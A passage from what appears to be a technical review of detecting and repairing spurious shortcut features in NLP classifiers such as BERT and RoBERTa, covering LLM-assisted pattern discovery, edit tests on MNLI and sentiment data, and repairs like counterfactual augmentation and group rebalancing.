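3. GPT-4o rewrites texts so that the rule becomes false but the correct label stays the same. Qwen3-32B judges the new text's label without seeing the intended one. A pattern counts as exploited if the edits lower the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with p below 0.01.
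4. The same rules divide the training data into groups by pattern and label. Retraining on groups of equal size, or a related method, then weakens the link.

The main experiment used the sentence pairs from MNLI. GPT-4o suggested 625 patterns, of which 172 remained after repairs and the removal of duplicates. The edits confirmed nine of the final ten for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Four of the ten illustrate the range:

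| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Pairs of texts | Average fall in probability | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.5 | 106 | 15.0 points | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.9 | 421 | 7.9 points | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradicts | 8.1 | 47 | 10.1 points | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradicts | 10.0 | 27 | 7.4 points | Neither |

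The pattern with the highest odds ratio was the only one not confirmed as exploited in either model. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a model does not necessarily use a strong association in the data. That is true in general, but this case supports it only weakly. The average fall was well above the 3-point minimum and close to that for negation, which had 421 pairs. This pattern had only 27 pairs, which by their own estimate gave the test about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the observed size, so the pattern is better described as "unconfirmed" than as "not exploited".

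A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted edits preserved the label. But GPT-4o often removed several patterns at once, so the measured fall can overstate the effect of each pattern.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested the repairs on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on words the two sentences share. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4 per cent, barely better than guessing, to 65.0 per cent, and RoBERTa's rose from 74.5 to 78.6 per cent. BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell by at most 1.2 points.

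The best results came from a related method, which trains a simple model on the patterns alone so that the main model learns mostly what the patterns can't explain. Fine-tuning BERT on balanced groups reached only 56.8 per cent. A simpler search for suspect patterns, based on single-word statistics, also achieved much of the gain. With one version of the repair, its patterns reached 60.5 per cent in a single training run, compared with an average of 63.8 per cent over three runs for UNMASK's patterns.

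The edit test shows whether a model uses a pattern, but a person still has to judge whether the pattern is spurious. In a dataset of toxic comments, the largest confirmed effect was for words such as "idiot" and "stupid", which most readers would accept as evidence of toxicity.

### What the null result on sentiment means

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the procedure to BERT classifiers for film-review sentences (SST-2) and full reviews (IMDB). It selected ten patterns for each dataset, of which five on SST-2 and eight on IMDB appeared in enough texts to be tested. The classifiers exploited none of the tested patterns. The average fall in probability was 0.26 percentage points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDB.

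This doesn't rule out neutral words such as "time" as spurious features, because the procedure never tested any. All the selected patterns involved opinion words or phrases, such as "stupid", "excellent" and "not enough". The filter favours frequent patterns with strong links to a label, and in reviews those are mostly expressions of opinion. In the constructed case, the "Running time" line has an odds ratio of about 4.2 and occurs in 4.8 per cent of positive reviews. Both figures are lower than for any of the ten patterns selected on IMDB, so the procedure would probably not have selected the line.

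The result also doesn't mean that BERT ignores "excellent". The edited review still has to be positive, so it usually contains other praise that keeps the prediction about the same. The test also measures changes in probability, which are small when the classifier is confident. A fall from 5 to 4 in log-odds lowers the probability by only about 1.1 percentage points, short of the 3-point minimum, so a word with a correct SHAP value of +1 could fail. For a confident sentiment classifier, it is better to measure the effect of an edit in log-odds.

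Ravuru and Srivastava say they expected removing opinion words to have no effect because these words express what the label measures. But that would explain why a good classifier uses the words, which makes it a poor explanation for why removing them has no effect. It is more likely that the text contained other praise or that the predictions were already confident.

A link between a word and a label is not enough reason to alter a model. When Ravuru and Srivastava skipped the edit test and retrained the last layer of the IMDB classifier on groups balanced by the eight unconfirmed patterns, accuracy on IMDB fell slightly, from 92.1 to 91.9 per cent. It rose by 1.2 points on SST-2 but fell by 0.8 on Yelp reviews and 3.7 on tweets. These results come from one training run of one type of model, so the small differences may be due to chance, but they show no sign of an overall benefit.

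### Four repairs

Once the developer has confirmed that the model relies on the "Running time" line, they can break its link with positive reviews in several ways. Of the 600 training reviews that contain the line, 80 per cent are positive.

| Repair | Share of positive reviews with the line | Cost in the constructed case |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the line from all texts | The line no longer occurs | One text-processing rule and one retraining |
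| Rewrite the 600 reviews to reverse their opinions, and add them | 50% | $390 at $0.65 per review, and one retraining |
| Leave out 360 positive reviews that have the line | 50% | 1.8% of the training data, and one retraining |
| Add 600 more reviews with the line from the same website | 80% | 600 new labels, and one retraining |
| Add 1,000 reviews with the line from the balanced website | 61% | 1,000 new labels, and one retraining |

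Deleting the whole running-time line is the best choice, because a film's length isn't needed to judge whether a review is favourable. Deleting only the word "time" would be a mistake, because the classifier could still recognise the line by "running" and "minutes", and it would lose a useful word in "a waste of time".

Wang and Culotta tested wider deletion by removing words from word-count models in order of predicted spuriousness. AUC rose by up to 20 points on film reviews and 30 on Kindle reviews for sentences in which spurious words had misled the model, but it fell by about 20 points on both datasets for sentences in which those words had helped. The latter were more common, so overall performance gradually declined.

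**Counterfactual examples** work because people who rewrite a review to reverse its label leave irrelevant words alone, so words such as "horror" occur equally often with both labels. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 for each rewritten text, and a review took about five minutes to rewrite. The study cost $10,778, including language-inference pairs and verification. Adding 1,700 rewritten reviews to 19,000 ordinary ones raised BERT's accuracy on rewritten test reviews by 5.6 points, to 93.9 per cent, without lowering its accuracy on ordinary reviews. Naive Bayes still did no better than guessing on the rewritten reviews, at 48.4 per cent.

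These gains may not be due only to the removal of shortcuts. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SALAD*, trained RoBERTa on the same 1,700 reviews with several kinds of additional data. The last column averages their results for restaurant reviews, film-review sentences, food reviews and tweets:

| Training data | Original reviews | Rewritten reviews | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews only | 94.1% | 92.3% | 85.6% |
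| With random word changes | 93.6% | 93.7% | 90.4% |
| With human counterfactuals | 93.2% | 95.5% | 88.9% |
| SALAD | 93.8% | 95.9% | 92.2% |

Random word changes, which keep the label, helped more on other sources than human counterfactuals did. They also cost almost nothing, so a developer should try them as a comparison before paying for rewritten reviews. SALAD combines counterfactuals written by a language model with copies of each review in which some function words are hidden. It trains the classifier to give the original and the copy similar internal vectors, and the counterfactual a different one. Used alone, the language model's counterfactuals scored 89.6 per cent on other sources, about as good as the human ones.

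Adding counterfactuals can also teach a model to ignore relevant features. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) attribute this to editors changing only some of the relevant features, which leaves the unedited ones occurring with both labels, as a spurious word does. Joshi and He prove that, in a simplified linear model, this can produce larger errors than adding no counterfactuals. In experiments on SNLI, training RoBERTa on edits that only inserted words reduced its accuracy from 75.2 to 67.8 per cent on edits that replaced words.

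Counterfactual edits can even strengthen a shortcut. Joshi and He found that people often created contradictions by adding a negation. Training with these counterfactuals rather than the same amount of ordinary data lowered accuracy from 57.5 to 49.6 per cent on sentence pairs where negation was misleading. For sentiment, the equivalent risk is that editors all change the star rating and the adjectives but never a negation or a sarcastic remark.

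*CoBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses several classifiers to decide which words the counterfactuals should keep. It collects the most important words from each classifier, treating those shared by most classifiers as genuine and the rest as spurious. A language model then changes the parts of the text with genuine words to reverse the label, while the spurious words are kept. One weakness is that different classifiers trained on the same data often learn the same shortcut. All five retrained copies in the constructed case relied on the "Running time" line, so a vote among them would probably count it as genuine.

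Jin and colleagues report that their counterfactuals raised BERT's accuracy on Kaushik and colleagues' rewritten film reviews from 52.3 to 87.2 per cent. Kaushik and colleagues' own BERT model scored 82.2 per cent, so much of the reported gain may come from a weak baseline.

**Rebalancing groups** is inexpensive if a rule can identify the feature. A full UNMASK run on MNLI cost $9.54 in language-model fees, most of it for writing the edits. The best evidence for this repair comes from the toxic-comments dataset, where the groups combined a label with a mention of a religion, race, gender or sexual orientation. Retraining only BERT's last layer on balanced groups raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 59.0 to 71.8 per cent, slightly above the 70.1 per cent that an earlier study achieved with hand-labelled groups. Average accuracy fell from 92.6 to 91.0 per cent. On MNLI, however,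 the same retraining lowered BERT's accuracy by 3.4 points without making it more robust.

**More data** helps only if the new texts weaken the link. Gardner and colleagues explain this with a model of biased collection, in which people discard texts that combine a feature with one of two labels with probability r. If the feature is uninformative without this bias, the share of the other label among the texts that remain is

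$$p=\frac{1}{2-r}$$

The formula doesn't include the number of texts, so the share for the "Running time" line, where r = 0.75, stays at 80 per cent however many reviews the developer adds from the same website. Doubling the 600 reviews would only raise the line's z from 14.7 to 20.8. Adding reviews from a website with a different mix of labels weakens the link, but even 1,000 of them would leave the share at 61 per cent.

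The developer should repeat the edit test after a repair, because a shortcut can become weaker without disappearing. Ravuru and Srivastava repeated it after three versions of balanced-group retraining on MNLI and found that the average effect of the confirmed patterns on BERT's predictions had fallen by 60 to 62 per cent.
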